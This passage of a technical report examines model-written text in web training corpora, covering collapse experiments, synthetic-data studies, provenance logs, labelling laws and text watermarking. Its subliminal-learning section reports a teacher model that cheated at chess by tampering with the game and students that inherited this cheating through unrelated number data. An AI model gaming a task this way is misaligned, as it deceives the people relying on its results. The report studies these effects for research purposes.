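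That is still far below 32.8. Pew may have used a stricter cut-off, and Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which removed about two-fifths of all captures. These differences may not explain the whole gap. Together, the two studies suggest a share between a tenth and a third for English pages.

The estimates agree more closely on the trend, and new pages contain far more model-written text than the web as a whole. Bestvater and colleagues' detector flagged over a third of pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. According to the methodology for Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a publication date, and these are not a random subset. The methodology also cites Dolezal and colleagues, who used the Internet Archive and reached the same figure, 35 per cent, for newly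 published websites.

Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share of English-only pages containing model-written text has grown by 10.8 percentage points a year since January 2025. At that rate, more than half would contain it by early 2028. Growth may slow before then. The marketing firm Graphite found that the share among new English articles stayed roughly level from early 2025 to early 2026. If that continues, the share for the whole web will level off near the share for new pages.

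These percentages don't measure λ directly. They count pages instead of words, and a page with a few edited paragraphs counts as much as one that a chatbot wrote entirely. Developers also discard most crawled text, combine old crawls with new ones, and add synthetic data on purpose. The detectors don't identify which company's model wrote a page, so we don't know how much of the web a developer's own models wrote.

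### Experiments with replaced and accumulated data

The best-known demonstration of harm is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They then had the model write a continuation for every 64-token block of the articles, and trained the next generation on these continuations. They measured perplexity on real test articles. Perplexity is e raised to the average log loss. It expresses the model's uncertainty as roughly the number of equally likely next tokens, so lower is better.

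Training on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity then rose by 20 to 28 points over nine further generations trained without real articles. In a second experiment, each generation also received a random tenth of the real articles, and the damage was minor. In the loops without real data, later generations produced more sequences to which the first model assigned high probability, and also more that the first model would never have produced.

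The loop without real data discards all data from earlier generations. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping it. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Each generation wrote a new dataset of the same size, which either replaced the previous data or was added to it. The test loss rose in every version of the experiment when the data was replaced, and stayed level or fell when it accumulated.

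Because the accumulating models had more data, Gerstgrasser and colleagues also tested a dataset that grew just as fast but was entirely synthetic. Loss still rose, though more slowly than under replacement. Their analysis of simple linear models explains the pattern. Under replacement, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of generations. Under accumulation, generation i adds error in proportion to 1/i², because its mistakes make up an ever smaller part of the pool. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... stays below 1.65, so the total error never exceeds 1.65 times that of the first model. With the growing but fully synthetic dataset, generation i adds error in proportion to 1/i, and that sum grows without limit.

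Accumulation did not work perfectly for an image model trained on photographs of faces. Its error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared from the pictures it generated.

Accumulation also requires more computing power with each generation, because the training pool keeps growing. In *Collapse or Thrive?* (2025), Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues therefore tested a loop in which real and generated data accumulate but each generation trains on a fixed-size sample. Performance declined gradually, whereas replacement caused rapid deterioration.

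Keeping the real data doesn't prevent collapse for every kind of model. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) constructs an artificial family of distributions for which a model fits n real samples well, but has a fixed chance of collapsing once n of its own samples are added. The first model puts a tiny probability on a region that contains no real data. Eventually one of its samples lands there, and in the next fit that sample is strong evidence for a badly wrong answer.

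### One real observation per generation

Exponential families are a broad class of statistical models, including the coin toss, in which a few averages determine each model. Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) proved in *Lost in Retraining* that in a closed loop, each of these averages follows an unbiased random walk, like the estimated average in the earlier example. This happens because maximum likelihood, the fit that minimises log loss on the data, sets the model's averages equal to those of its training data. If an average has fixed limits, its walk must eventually settle, which it can do only when every generated item gives the same value and chance has no more effect.

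For example, a model of a coin that starts at 70 per cent heads has a 70 per cent chance of eventually producing only heads and a 30 per cent chance of eventually producing only tails.

Jangjoo and colleagues then gave each generation one observation from outside the loop alongside M generated ones. In a model equivalent to a set of coins, this prevented collapse however large M was. One observation among a million would make almost no difference in ordinary statistics, but in a loop even a weak effect adds up over the generations if its direction is constant, because the generated data don't systematically move the model towards any particular value.

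However, avoiding collapse in this way doesn't make the model accurate. Their formula for the long-run spread of the estimates has the same form as the likelihood from 2m observations, where m is the number of outside observations per generation. With m = 1, the loop retains about as much information as two real tosses of the coin. For a coin with a true rate of 0.7, the formula implies that the estimates are right on average but typically off by 0.26.

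A prior can also prevent collapse, though not always. Jangjoo and colleagues had each generation choose the model's most probable parameter values given its prior and data. Without outside observations, the long-run distribution of the estimates is proportional to the square of the prior and retains nothing from the original dataset. The model still produces varied outputs, but this is a poor outcome for anyone who wants a posterior given real data. In their example with a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, however, the estimated average fell to zero despite the prior, and one outside observation per generation was enough to stop this.

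### Gains from synthetic data

Experiments at larger scale have often found that generated text helps. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 language models of up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens. They compared ordinary Common Crawl text with three kinds of text generated by one 7-billion-parameter model: web pages rewritten in clear encyclopedic English, web pages rewritten as questions and answers, and new textbook chapters on topics taken from the crawl. They measured average loss on a varied collection of English text.

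| Synthetic text | Used alone | Mixed with web text | Best share in a finer search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear rewrites of web pages | No better than web text | A one-third share reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster with large datasets | About 30% |
| Question-and-answer rewrites | No better than web text | Similar gain; one-third and two-thirds shares performed alike as data grew | About 50% for small runs, falling towards 30% |
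| New textbook chapters | Clearly worse | A one-third share overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens; a two-thirds share stayed behind | Often below 5% for small runs, rising with scale |

A more capable generator didn't always produce better training text. An 8-billion-parameter model did better than a 3-billion one, but a 70-billion one did no better than the 8-billion model, and its clear rewrites were consistently worse.

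These gains are real, though the comparison somewhat favours synthetic text. The web text was unfiltered, so part of the benefit of rewriting may come from cleaning up messy pages. Kang and colleagues also note that they did not examine what happens beyond one generation.

*It's All Training* (2026) uses a fully synthetic corpus, SYNTH (λ = 1). Its developers, at the French company PleIAs and several universities, started from 58,698 Wikipedia articles and used language models to turn each passage into about a hundred questions with answers and written reasoning. A 600-million-parameter model trained on the result scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests than identical models trained on Wikipedia or educational documents, even after those models received extra training in the test format. It came within 5 points of Qwen3-0.6B, a model of similar size trained on far more data.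 It did substantially worse on tests of broad web knowledge, which the developers attribute to the limited set of source articles.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. Shumailov and colleagues use the word for a process that begins with the loss of rare content, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it for error that keeps growing from one generation to the next. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Dohmatob and colleagues use it to mean that adding more data stops improving the model. Kang and colleagues describe that paper as finding that a synthetic share of only 1 per cent can cause this, both in theory and in a test with a 124-million-parameter model trained on children's stories.

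The same model can therefore count as collapsed or healthy, depending on the standard. Suppose the true rate of an event is 0.7, an older model puts it at 0.6, and 1 per cent of the training records come from that model. The target is then 0.699, which is 0.001 too low. With 210,000 records, random error is also about 0.001, and more data of the same kind helps little beyond that point. This is a failure by the standard of *Strong Model Collapse*, but not by that of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, since an error of 0.001 that never grows is harmless for most purposes.

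The sampling method also matters. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which kept only the five most probable continuations at each step and so removed rare wording, much as a lower temperature does. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' replacement loops, loss rose faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0. Xie and Hu's survey, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), lists several common settings with the same effect.

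Generated items also differ in how much real information they contain. A rewritten web page keeps most of the facts of the original, which a person may have written from observation, while a textbook chapter generated from a topic takes its facts from the generator. This fits the results of Kang and colleagues, who saw patterns resembling collapse in textbook-style text but none in the rewrites. It also helps explain how SYNTH can work at λ = 1, since its questions are based on real articles. The synthetic share alone is therefore not enough to determine how much a training set still depends on real observations.

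The experiments that repeated the loop over many generations used small models, while Kang and colleagues' much larger models went through it only once. Leading developers differ from both because they train models with far more than 3 billion parameters and have been collecting web text since chatbots became common.

On this evidence, a model is unlikely to break down suddenly if its developer keeps the old data and continues to add real text. Models broke down mostly in experiments that discarded real data, which few developers have reason to do. A gradual disappearance of rare content, or a small lasting bias, is more plausible and harder to notice, because a model's average loss depends mostly on common text.

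### Good scores with a shifted target

A training target meant to match the posterior given real observations can move away from it while the model still scores well on benchmarks. The dispute over collapse leaves out this possibility.

SYNTH shows how this can happen by design. Its developers made one question in five call for a refusal, a correction or a cautious answer, so that models would learn not to answer everything confidently. That is sensible for a chatbot, but a predictor trained to match the corpus would learn how often the developers wanted caution rather than how often the evidence is unclear.

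The choice of test data can also conceal a shift. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' language experiments was already model-written. Their test loss measures how close later models stayed to that original dataset, and it would be just as low if the dataset had misrepresented how people write for children.

Many benchmarks, like zero–one loss, measure only whether the model's top answer is correct. A model that gives an event its true rate of 0.7 would therefore score the same as one that gives it 0.83, the value on which the earlier reduced-temperature loop settled. Someone using the second model to judge the risk that the event would *not* happen would put it at 17 per cent, when the real observations support 30.

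## Provenance tracking

A developer who wants to keep a model's outputs from shifting the training target must first be able to identify those outputs in the data. Provenance tracking means recording where a text came from when it is generated or collected, so that nobody has to guess later from its wording. The record may be stored on the developer's own servers, inside the file, or in the metadata that a web crawler keeps about each page.

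### Matching a crawl against an output log

A company that runs a model on its own computers can keep a copy of every answer, with the model version and the time. Before the next training run, it can compare newly collected pages with this log and flag those that match.

The comparison that takes the least computation uses a hash, a short code computed from a text. Identical texts always have the same hash, but adding one comma changes it completely. Developers can detect edited copies by hashing every run of, say, 13 consecutive words. An answer of 300 words contains 288 such runs. If an editor changes each word with a probability of 5 per cent, a run stays intact with probability 0.95¹³, or 0.51, and about 148 runs still match. With 20 per cent of the words changed, about 16 match, which is far more than coincidence would normally produce. With half the words changed, the expected number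 is 0.04, and after translation no runs match. This method can also find a single quoted sentence in a long news article, provided the sentence has at least 13 words.

Embeddings can catch heavier rewriting. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) stored 15 million generated texts and searched them for the closest match to each suspect text. They detected 80 to 97 per cent of paraphrased outputs while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of human-written texts.

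That error rate matters on the open web. Suppose 1 per cent of crawled pages contain the developer's own outputs, and the search catches 90 per cent of them. It then flags 0.9 per cent of all pages correctly and 0.99 per cent wrongly, so more than half the flagged pages contain none of the developer's outputs. A bigger log makes this worse, because a human-written page is more likely to resemble something in it.

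A match also doesn't show who wrote the text first. If a journalist pastes an article into a chatbot and asks for spelling corrections, the log will contain almost the whole article. A developer who deletes every match would delete the journalist's work. Dates settle some of these cases, for example when the crawler captured the article before the journalist pasted it.

Logs have gaps as well. A developer has no record of what people generate after downloading a model's weights, and no access to other companies' logs. Conversations contain personal information, so privacy rules and company policies limit how long the developer may keep them. With a 30-day log, the developer can't identify an answer that someone posted six months ago. Storing only hashes of the text reduces the privacy risk, but the developer can then no longer compare texts by meaning, and anyone who has the hash of a short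 phrase can try to recover the phrase by hashing likely guesses until one matches.

### Signed metadata

The main standard for recording a file's origin in its metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Its Content Credentials contain a hash of the content, a digital signature, and statements about how someone made or changed the file. Software can detect whether anyone has altered the content or the statements since the signing by recomputing the hash and checking the signature against the signer's public certificate.

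Once a file's provenance credential is lost, it can't be used to identify where the file came from. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists format conversion, re-saving and screenshots among the ways to lose it. Text copied out of a language model's chat window isn't a file at all, and free-form text cannot carry metadata (Lomba and Sequeira Roldão, 2026, *The transparency of AI-generated content*). Providers therefore mark such text with a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words.

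Neither kind of mark proves authorship. Anthropic warns that a mark may be present because someone used Claude to proofread, translate or summarise another person's text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of communications staff who draft a press release and have Claude tidy it up. A translated witness statement still contains what the witness saw, so it calls for different treatment in a training set from a press release that Claude invented, which would contain no observation.

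Lomba and Sequeira Roldão describe a European code of practice that recommends recording the system's name, the model version, the time and the type of operation. A developer could use the model version to identify its own model's outputs, and the type of operation to keep the translations. But these fields are optional, and they raise privacy questions. In its comments on a draft of the code, the human rights group WITNESS (2026) objected that the measure on signed metadata did not address privacy, although there is disagreement about which of that metadata counts as personal data.

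### Source, author and date fields

Crawlers record the address of each page and the time they fetched it. FineWeb keeps both for every document, but it has no field for the author. The fetch time shows only that the text existed by then, so a page fetched in 2026 may date from 2009. Most pages have no publication date that would show when they were written.

A web address is useful when the site's practices are known. For example, a weather service's archive of measurements is a better source of observations than a site that publishes 500 generated articles a day. On mixed sites such as forums, the address is little help, and the username identifies the person who posted the text but not the chatbot that may have written it. Code repositories have the same weakness. In the count of Claude Code's commits, nearly all appeared under other accounts.

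Dataset builders also discard information. When they extract the main text from a page, they often drop the byline and any notice that AI helped write it. When they remove duplicates, they usually keep one copy and discard the other copies' URLs, which might have shown that 40 sites published the same paragraph within a day of a chatbot first producing it.

### Legal duties to mark AI output

Until recently, marking was mostly voluntary. Three jurisdictions now require it, though they differ in how they treat text.

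| Law | Start date | Machine-readable marking of text |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Required |
| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Required in the metadata of generated files; watermarks encouraged |
| California's AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026, after a 2025 amendment postponed it | Not required; the law covers images, video and audio |

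In the EU, the later date comes from Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which gave older systems four more months (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). A provider that fails to mark its output risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网, 2026, *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%*). The duty to mark output doesn't apply to systems that only assist with editing and don't substantially change what the user put in.

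The code of practice is a voluntary way of meeting the duty. About 190 companies and organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission. Signatories generally have to use at least two kinds of mark, but one is enough for free-form text. The law firm Freshfields reports that they must watermark such text if it is longer than 200 tokens, and that internal logging is optional. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detection systems work together. For now, anyone checking for watermarks has to try each provider's system in turn, as the news-industry standards body IPTC points out.

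China's measures require both visible and hidden labels, and online platforms must check files that users upload for the hidden ones. A provider may leave out the visible label if a user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling, but must then keep a log for at least six months. California's law applies to providers with more than a million monthly users.

These laws are meant to stop people from being deceived, and they apply to those who generate or publish content. A company that collects training data doesn't have to look for the marks. The laws also don't help with text already on the web, because most of what chatbots wrote between late 2022 and the summer of 2026 is unmarked and will stay that way.

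### Labelling instead of deleting

Once developers have identified a model's output, they can delete it or keep it with a label. In theory, both methods give the same target for learning how people write. Suppose 30 per cent of a corpus is model-written and developers can identify four-fifths of that from their records. Deleting the identified text leaves 6 parts of model-written text to 70 parts of human text, a synthetic share of 7.9 per cent. If the developers instead label it and train the network to predict text given its label, the text labelled "human" has the same synthetic share, and the network can still learn how models write from the 24 parts labelled "model".

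Scientist AI, proposed by Bengio and colleagues, would take labelling further by converting most ordinary text into the attributed records described earlier, with the venue and date of each claim. In their example, the dataset records that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, rather than the claim alone. The predictor can then assign full probability to the FAQ having said this and almost none to the claim itself.

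The same treatment works for a model's output. In the earlier coin example, recording that "version 1 of the model generated 60 heads and 30 tails" leaves the belief about the coin at Beta(8, 4), because the generated flips contain no new information about the coin.

Deletion would also leave Beta(8, 4), so it works equally well for the coin. Labelling works better when other records depend on the output. Suppose ten people post that a dam is unsafe, and one independent warning would triple the odds that it is. Ten independent warnings would multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. But if all ten people had repeated a chatbot's answer, and that answer rested on data already in the set, the odds shouldn't change. Keeping the chatbot's answer in the dataset, with its date, at least makes it possible to consider that the posts repeat it, whereas deleting it leaves ten posts that look independent.

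The weak point is the labelling itself. Bengio and colleagues specify what the conversion must achieve but don't provide a finished method for it. If a forum user pastes in a chatbot's answer, the record "this user wrote X" is true but omits that a chatbot generated X.

### When publication is evidence

In the coin calculation, every generated flip entered the dataset. On the web, people choose which outputs to publish, and their choices may reflect information that the model didn't have.

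Suppose the model predicts that the next flip will be heads. A user flips the real coin and publishes the prediction only if it was right. Publication now tells the reader that the coin landed heads, so the belief should become Beta(9, 4), and the expected rate of heads should rise from 0.667 to 0.692. If D is the data the model saw and y is its output, the general rule is

P(θ | D, y, published) ∝ P(θ | D) × P(published | y, θ)

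Real users are less strict. If a user publishes 90 per cent of correct predictions and 30 per cent of wrong ones, a published "heads" has the likelihood 0.9θ + 0.3(1−θ), and the expected rate rises to 0.681. If she publishes whatever she finds amusing, regardless of the result, the likelihood doesn't depend on θ and the expected rate doesn't change.

Deleting a model's published outputs discards the evidence people added by choosing to publish them. Labeling the outputs with only the model's name loses it too, because the reader needs to know who published each output and whether they checked it. A programmer who runs generated code before sharing it adds evidence about whether it works, but a user who picks the prettiest of four generated pictures adds information about taste, not about the thing pictured. When the reason for publishing is unknown, the reader has to average over the possible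 reasons, and a reader who doesn't may mistake popularity for confirmation.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model's output can also pass on a trait when its content has no apparent connection with that trait, an effect called subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered this by giving a "teacher" model a preference, for example for owls, and having it continue lists of numbers. They removed any answer that was not in the required format, then trained a "student" model on the rest. When asked about animals, the student showed a preference for owls. The effect largely depended on the teacher and student starting from the same base model.

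An exact posterior would not come to prefer owls after seeing numbers from an owl-loving model, because the numbers might be evidence about that model but are no reason to prefer owls. A student network can pick up the preference because of how networks learn. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises the original theory, which is that training a student on a teacher's outputs moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's if both started from the same values. That movement can affect the student's answers on subjects the training data never mentioned.

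Tang and colleagues used small open models from the Pythia and OLMo families to test how much the teacher and student must have in common. They measured the probability each student gave to the animal its teacher was biased towards, and compared it with the probability given by control students trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
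|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting values, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting values, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting values and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

A student model can pick up a teacher's traits without sharing its base model, but the effect is far stronger when they share one. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports training two students on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student answered "cat" 57 to 80 per cent of the time, while a student from Meta's Llama family did so only a few per cent of the time. Traits may pass between model families more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects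 Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits passed between families when the prompts covered a wide range of subjects.

Models can pass on more than simple preferences in this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student from the same base model on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's accuracy at counting rose from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent. In another test, the teacher cheated at chess by tampering with the game, and a student trained only on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, up from 10.9 per cent before training. The letter-counting student learned from text alone, while the chess student learned from the teacher's probabilities for 32 possible next tokens at each step, which web pages don't contain.

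A trait can also persist through several generations of models. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built chains of ten models, each a fresh copy of the same base trained on numbers from the one before. The first students mentioned owls in 55.6 per cent of answers about animals, and the tenth generation still did in 21.1 per cent. They chose two of the three chains because their teachers produced many usable sequences, so a typical chain may pass the trait on less strongly.

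A filter that reads only the content will miss this kind of influence. The outputs of a developer's own models carry the greatest risk because successive versions often share a base, so a record that names the model is more useful than one that only labels a text "model-written". Even a complete record of texts can miss some influence. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge model that passed a trait to a student purely through the scores it gave to the student's own answers. The student saw nothing the judge wrote, so there was no text to trace.

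It is less clear how much of this happens in ordinary training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect disappeared when they retrained the whole network instead of using LoRA, which saves compute by training a small add-on. Tang and colleagues did see transfer with full retraining, but in a model of only 160 million parameters. The students in these experiments also trained largely or entirely on one teacher's data, whereas a web crawl mixes many sources. Scattered chatbot text has not been shown to have a strong effect on a large new model.

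For a network that shares a base with the source, deletion is safer than labelling, though it loses the evidence that labels would have kept. Nief and colleagues found that the student's trait depended heavily on context. One student trained with Qwen's standard opening instruction mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when that instruction was present, but in only 12.9 per cent without it, close to the untrained model's 8.9 per cent. A provenance label might confine a trait in the same way, but it could do so without removing the trait. When Vo and colleagues removed the standard instruction, their tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls, but measurements inside the network still showed a shift towards the teacher.

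### Influence that reaches people

If reading a chatbot's answers changes how a person writes or speaks, authorship records don't show it, because the author field is still correctly marked "human".

Researchers have measured this in speech, where people are less likely to be pasting generated text. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, analysed about 360,000 academic talks on YouTube and 770,000 podcast episodes. They found an abrupt rise, after ChatGPT's release, in words that it favours, including "delve", "meticulous" and "swift". The podcasts are better evidence than the talks, because some people giving talks may have read from a script that a chatbot wrote. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, looked only at unscripted conversation, using 22 million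 words from science and technology podcasts. Words associated with AI became moderately more common after 2022, while their everyday synonyms showed no consistent change. Neither study can show whether a given speaker picked up a word from a chatbot, a colleague or general fashion.

A few fashionable words would do little harm to a predictor, but opinions that people pick up from a model matter more. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked about 1,500 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the experimenters had set to favour one side. These participants were more likely to argue for that side, and their answers to a later survey moved in the same direction. An output log might catch the sentences they accepted from the assistant, but it would contain no match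 for their survey answers, because those answers were their own.

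## Filtering by watermark

A text watermark is part of the wording itself, so it still works after the developer has deleted its output logs. Readers can't see the pattern of word choices, but anyone with the secret key can test for it. Filtering training data was one of the earliest uses of text watermarks. According to *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025), Google Translate presumably used a watermark published in 2011 to keep its own translations out of later training data.

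### The green-list scheme

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed changing the scores just before the draw:

1. A program combines the preceding token with a secret key to seed a random number generator.
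2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which contains a fraction γ of the tokens, and a red list, which contains the rest.
3. The program adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token.
4. The model draws the next token from the resulting probabilities.

With δ = 2, the watermark multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e², or about 7.4. If the two tokens are equally likely, the green one's probability rises from 50 to 88 per cent. If the red token has a 99 per cent probability, the green one's rises only from 1 to 7 per cent, so the watermark seldom forces a strange choice.

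The same key and preceding token always produce the same lists, so a detector can rebuild them without running the model. It then counts the green tokens. Someone who writes without the key will use green tokens at a rate of about γ. If G of a text's T tokens are green, the z-score gives the distance from that expected count in standard deviations:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

If 130 of a text's 200 tokens are green and the green list holds half the vocabulary, the expected count is 100 and the standard deviation is √50, or 7.07, so z = 30 / 7.07 = 4.24. About one in 90,000 texts written without the key would score this high.

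Kirchenbauer and colleagues flagged texts with z above 4, which gives a false-positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. They tested the scheme on roughly 500 news-style passages of 200 tokens each, generated with δ = 2. The test caught 98.4 per cent of the passages, which contained 159.5 green tokens on average. In most of the passages it missed, the model had little choice of words, typically because it was reproducing memorised text.

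### SynthID-Text

The green-list scheme slightly changes how often a model uses each word, even when averaged over all possible lists. In the example above, the most likely word's average probability would fall from 99 per cent to about 98 per cent. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in 2024, has a setting that avoids this.

*Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (2026) describes the method as a tournament with m layers. The key and the last few tokens determine a separate scoring function for each layer. The sampler draws 2^m candidate tokens from the model's unchanged probabilities, with repeats allowed, and pairs them off. The candidate with the higher score in each pair goes on to the next layer, and the last candidate left becomes the next token.

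A single layer with scores of 0 or 1 is enough to show why the average stays the same. Suppose a model completing "The weather today was cold and…" gives "grey" a 70 per cent chance and "overcast" 30 per cent. The sampler draws two candidates and settles ties at random.

| Score of "grey" | Score of "overcast" | Chance that the model writes "grey" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70% |
| 0 | 1 | 49%, because both candidates must be "grey" |
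| 1 | 0 | 91%, because only two "overcast" candidates rule it out |
| 1 | 1 | 70% |

The four cases are equally likely over all possible keys, and the average is 70 per cent. But in 60.5 per cent of cases the chosen word has a score of 1, compared with 50 per cent for words chosen without the key. Over 400 choices like this one, the expected number of ones is 242 instead of 200, which gives a z-score of 4.2. Each extra layer adds evidence from the same words.

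If the same few tokens recur in a response, SynthID-Text samples the next word without the watermark (Desyatirikov, 2026, *Watermark Claims Under Test*). Otherwise the key would push the text towards the same continuation each time.

Google tested watermarking's effect on quality by marking part of Gemini's live traffic. The evaluation covered nearly 20 million responses, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026). Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) reports that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference, and that human raters who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality. These are good tests of whether users notice a difference, but they are less informative about particular skills. Desyatirikov cites studies in which watermarking made models worse at following instructions or at other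 tasks. The effect probably depends on the watermarking scheme and its strength.

OpenAI's scheme, textGrain, also leaves the average word probabilities unchanged. It limits how much of the model's randomness the key may use up, so repeated requests still get varied answers. This weakens the signal, as the title of *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) indicates. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports OpenAI's own figures for passages about psychology. At a target false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the detector found about 80 per cent of 200-token passages and 95 per cent of 400-token ones.

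### The effect on the human part of a corpus

A filter affects a training target through its selection function a(x), the probability that it keeps document x. If document x makes up a share P(x) of the human-written text, its share after filtering is proportional to P(x)a(x). When a(x) is the same for every human-written document, it cancels out, and the filter changes only the amount of human data.

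A watermark test has nearly the same false alarm rate on different kinds of human writing, such as legal contracts and teenagers' diaries, because whether a person's words land on the green list depends on a key that the person has never seen. A classifier that looks for chatbot style is more likely to wrongly flag people who write in that style.

Developers filtering training data can tolerate more false alarms than a teacher checking essays can. With 10 million human-written documents, a threshold of z = 4 would remove about 300 of them, and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent would remove 100,000. The larger loss would still be spread almost evenly across topics and styles, so it would hardly change the training target.

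The looser threshold also catches more model-written text. Suppose a weak watermark leaves an average of 130 green tokens in a 200-token passage. A threshold of z = 4 requires 129 green tokens and catches about 59 per cent of such passages. A threshold with a 1 per cent false-positive rate requires only 117 and catches about 98 per cent.

Most of the flagged pages may then be false positives, as in the earlier example of the embedding search. With z = 4 and the same assumptions, only about 1 flag in 300 would be wrong. A developer who only wants an undistorted corpus can use either threshold, but one who plans to label the flagged pages "model-written" needs z = 4.

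Each extra test on a page raises the chance of a false alarm. Checking each page against 20 companies' keys, with a 1 per cent false-positive rate for each, would wrongly flag 18 per cent of human-written pages. Checking a long page one passage at a time is worse for the training target, because the chance of error then grows with the page's length. At the same rate, a page with 50 passages has a 39 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Deleting only the flagged passage, or setting a single error rate for the whole document, avoids a bias against long documents.

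SynthID-Text's original design includes a Bayesian detector that learns from examples of marked and unmarked text. *TextSeal* (2026) reports that this detector's accuracy fell sharply on kinds of text it had not been trained on, and uses a z-score instead. A trained detector used to clean a varied corpus could bring back the dependence on topic that a secret key removes.

### Repeated and quoted passages

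The argument that false alarms fall evenly depends on each token giving fresh evidence, which repeated tokens don't. Suppose 15 of the 20 tokens in a song's chorus happen to be green, which has about a 2 per cent chance and gives z = 2.24. If the song repeats the chorus ten times and the detector counts every repetition, 150 of 200 tokens are green and z rises to 7.07. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated sequence only once, which brings z back to 2.24.

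Text repeated across documents can cause many false positives. A standard software licence may appear on a million pages, and if its wording scores highly under the key by chance, the filter will flag every copy. Removing duplicates before filtering limits these errors. Common phrases can also shift the scores of a whole subject. For example, if the key puts "Obama" on the green list after "Barack", articles about Barack Obama will score slightly higher. Seeding the lists with several preceding tokens instead of one makes such coincidences rarer, because documents share fewer long phrases.

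With quotations and translations, the watermark is real but the document also contains a person's work, as with some matches in an output log. Anthropic states that a translation by Claude carries a watermark because Claude chooses every word, while light proofreading may change too little for the watermark to be detected. A filter would therefore tend to delete human texts that Claude has translated and keep those it has lightly proofread.

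Like authorship records, the test misses downstream influence, because people who have picked up opinions from a chatbot still write without the key.

### Text that carries too little signal

A watermark only works where the model can choose between several acceptable words. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is right, so that word can't carry a signal. Most lines of code have the same problem, though Anthropic notes that comments offer some freedom.

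Kirchenbauer and colleagues derive how much signal to expect. They measure freedom of choice with a quantity they call spike entropy. With half the vocabulary green and δ = 2, it is

S = Σ pₖ / (1 + 0.76pₖ)

where pₖ is the probability of token k and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The expected green share of the text is at least 0.88 times the average value of S. When the next token is certain, S is 0.57 and the bound is 50 per cent, the same as for human writing. When the probability is spread over a great many tokens, S approaches 1 and the bound approaches 88 per cent. For their news-style passages, S averaged 0.807, which guarantees an average of at least 142 green tokens out of 200.

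The length of text needed for detection grows quickly as the green share approaches one half:

| Average share of green tokens | Tokens needed for an expected z-score of 4 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 44 |
| 65% | 178 |
| 55% | 1,600 |
| 52% | 10,000 |

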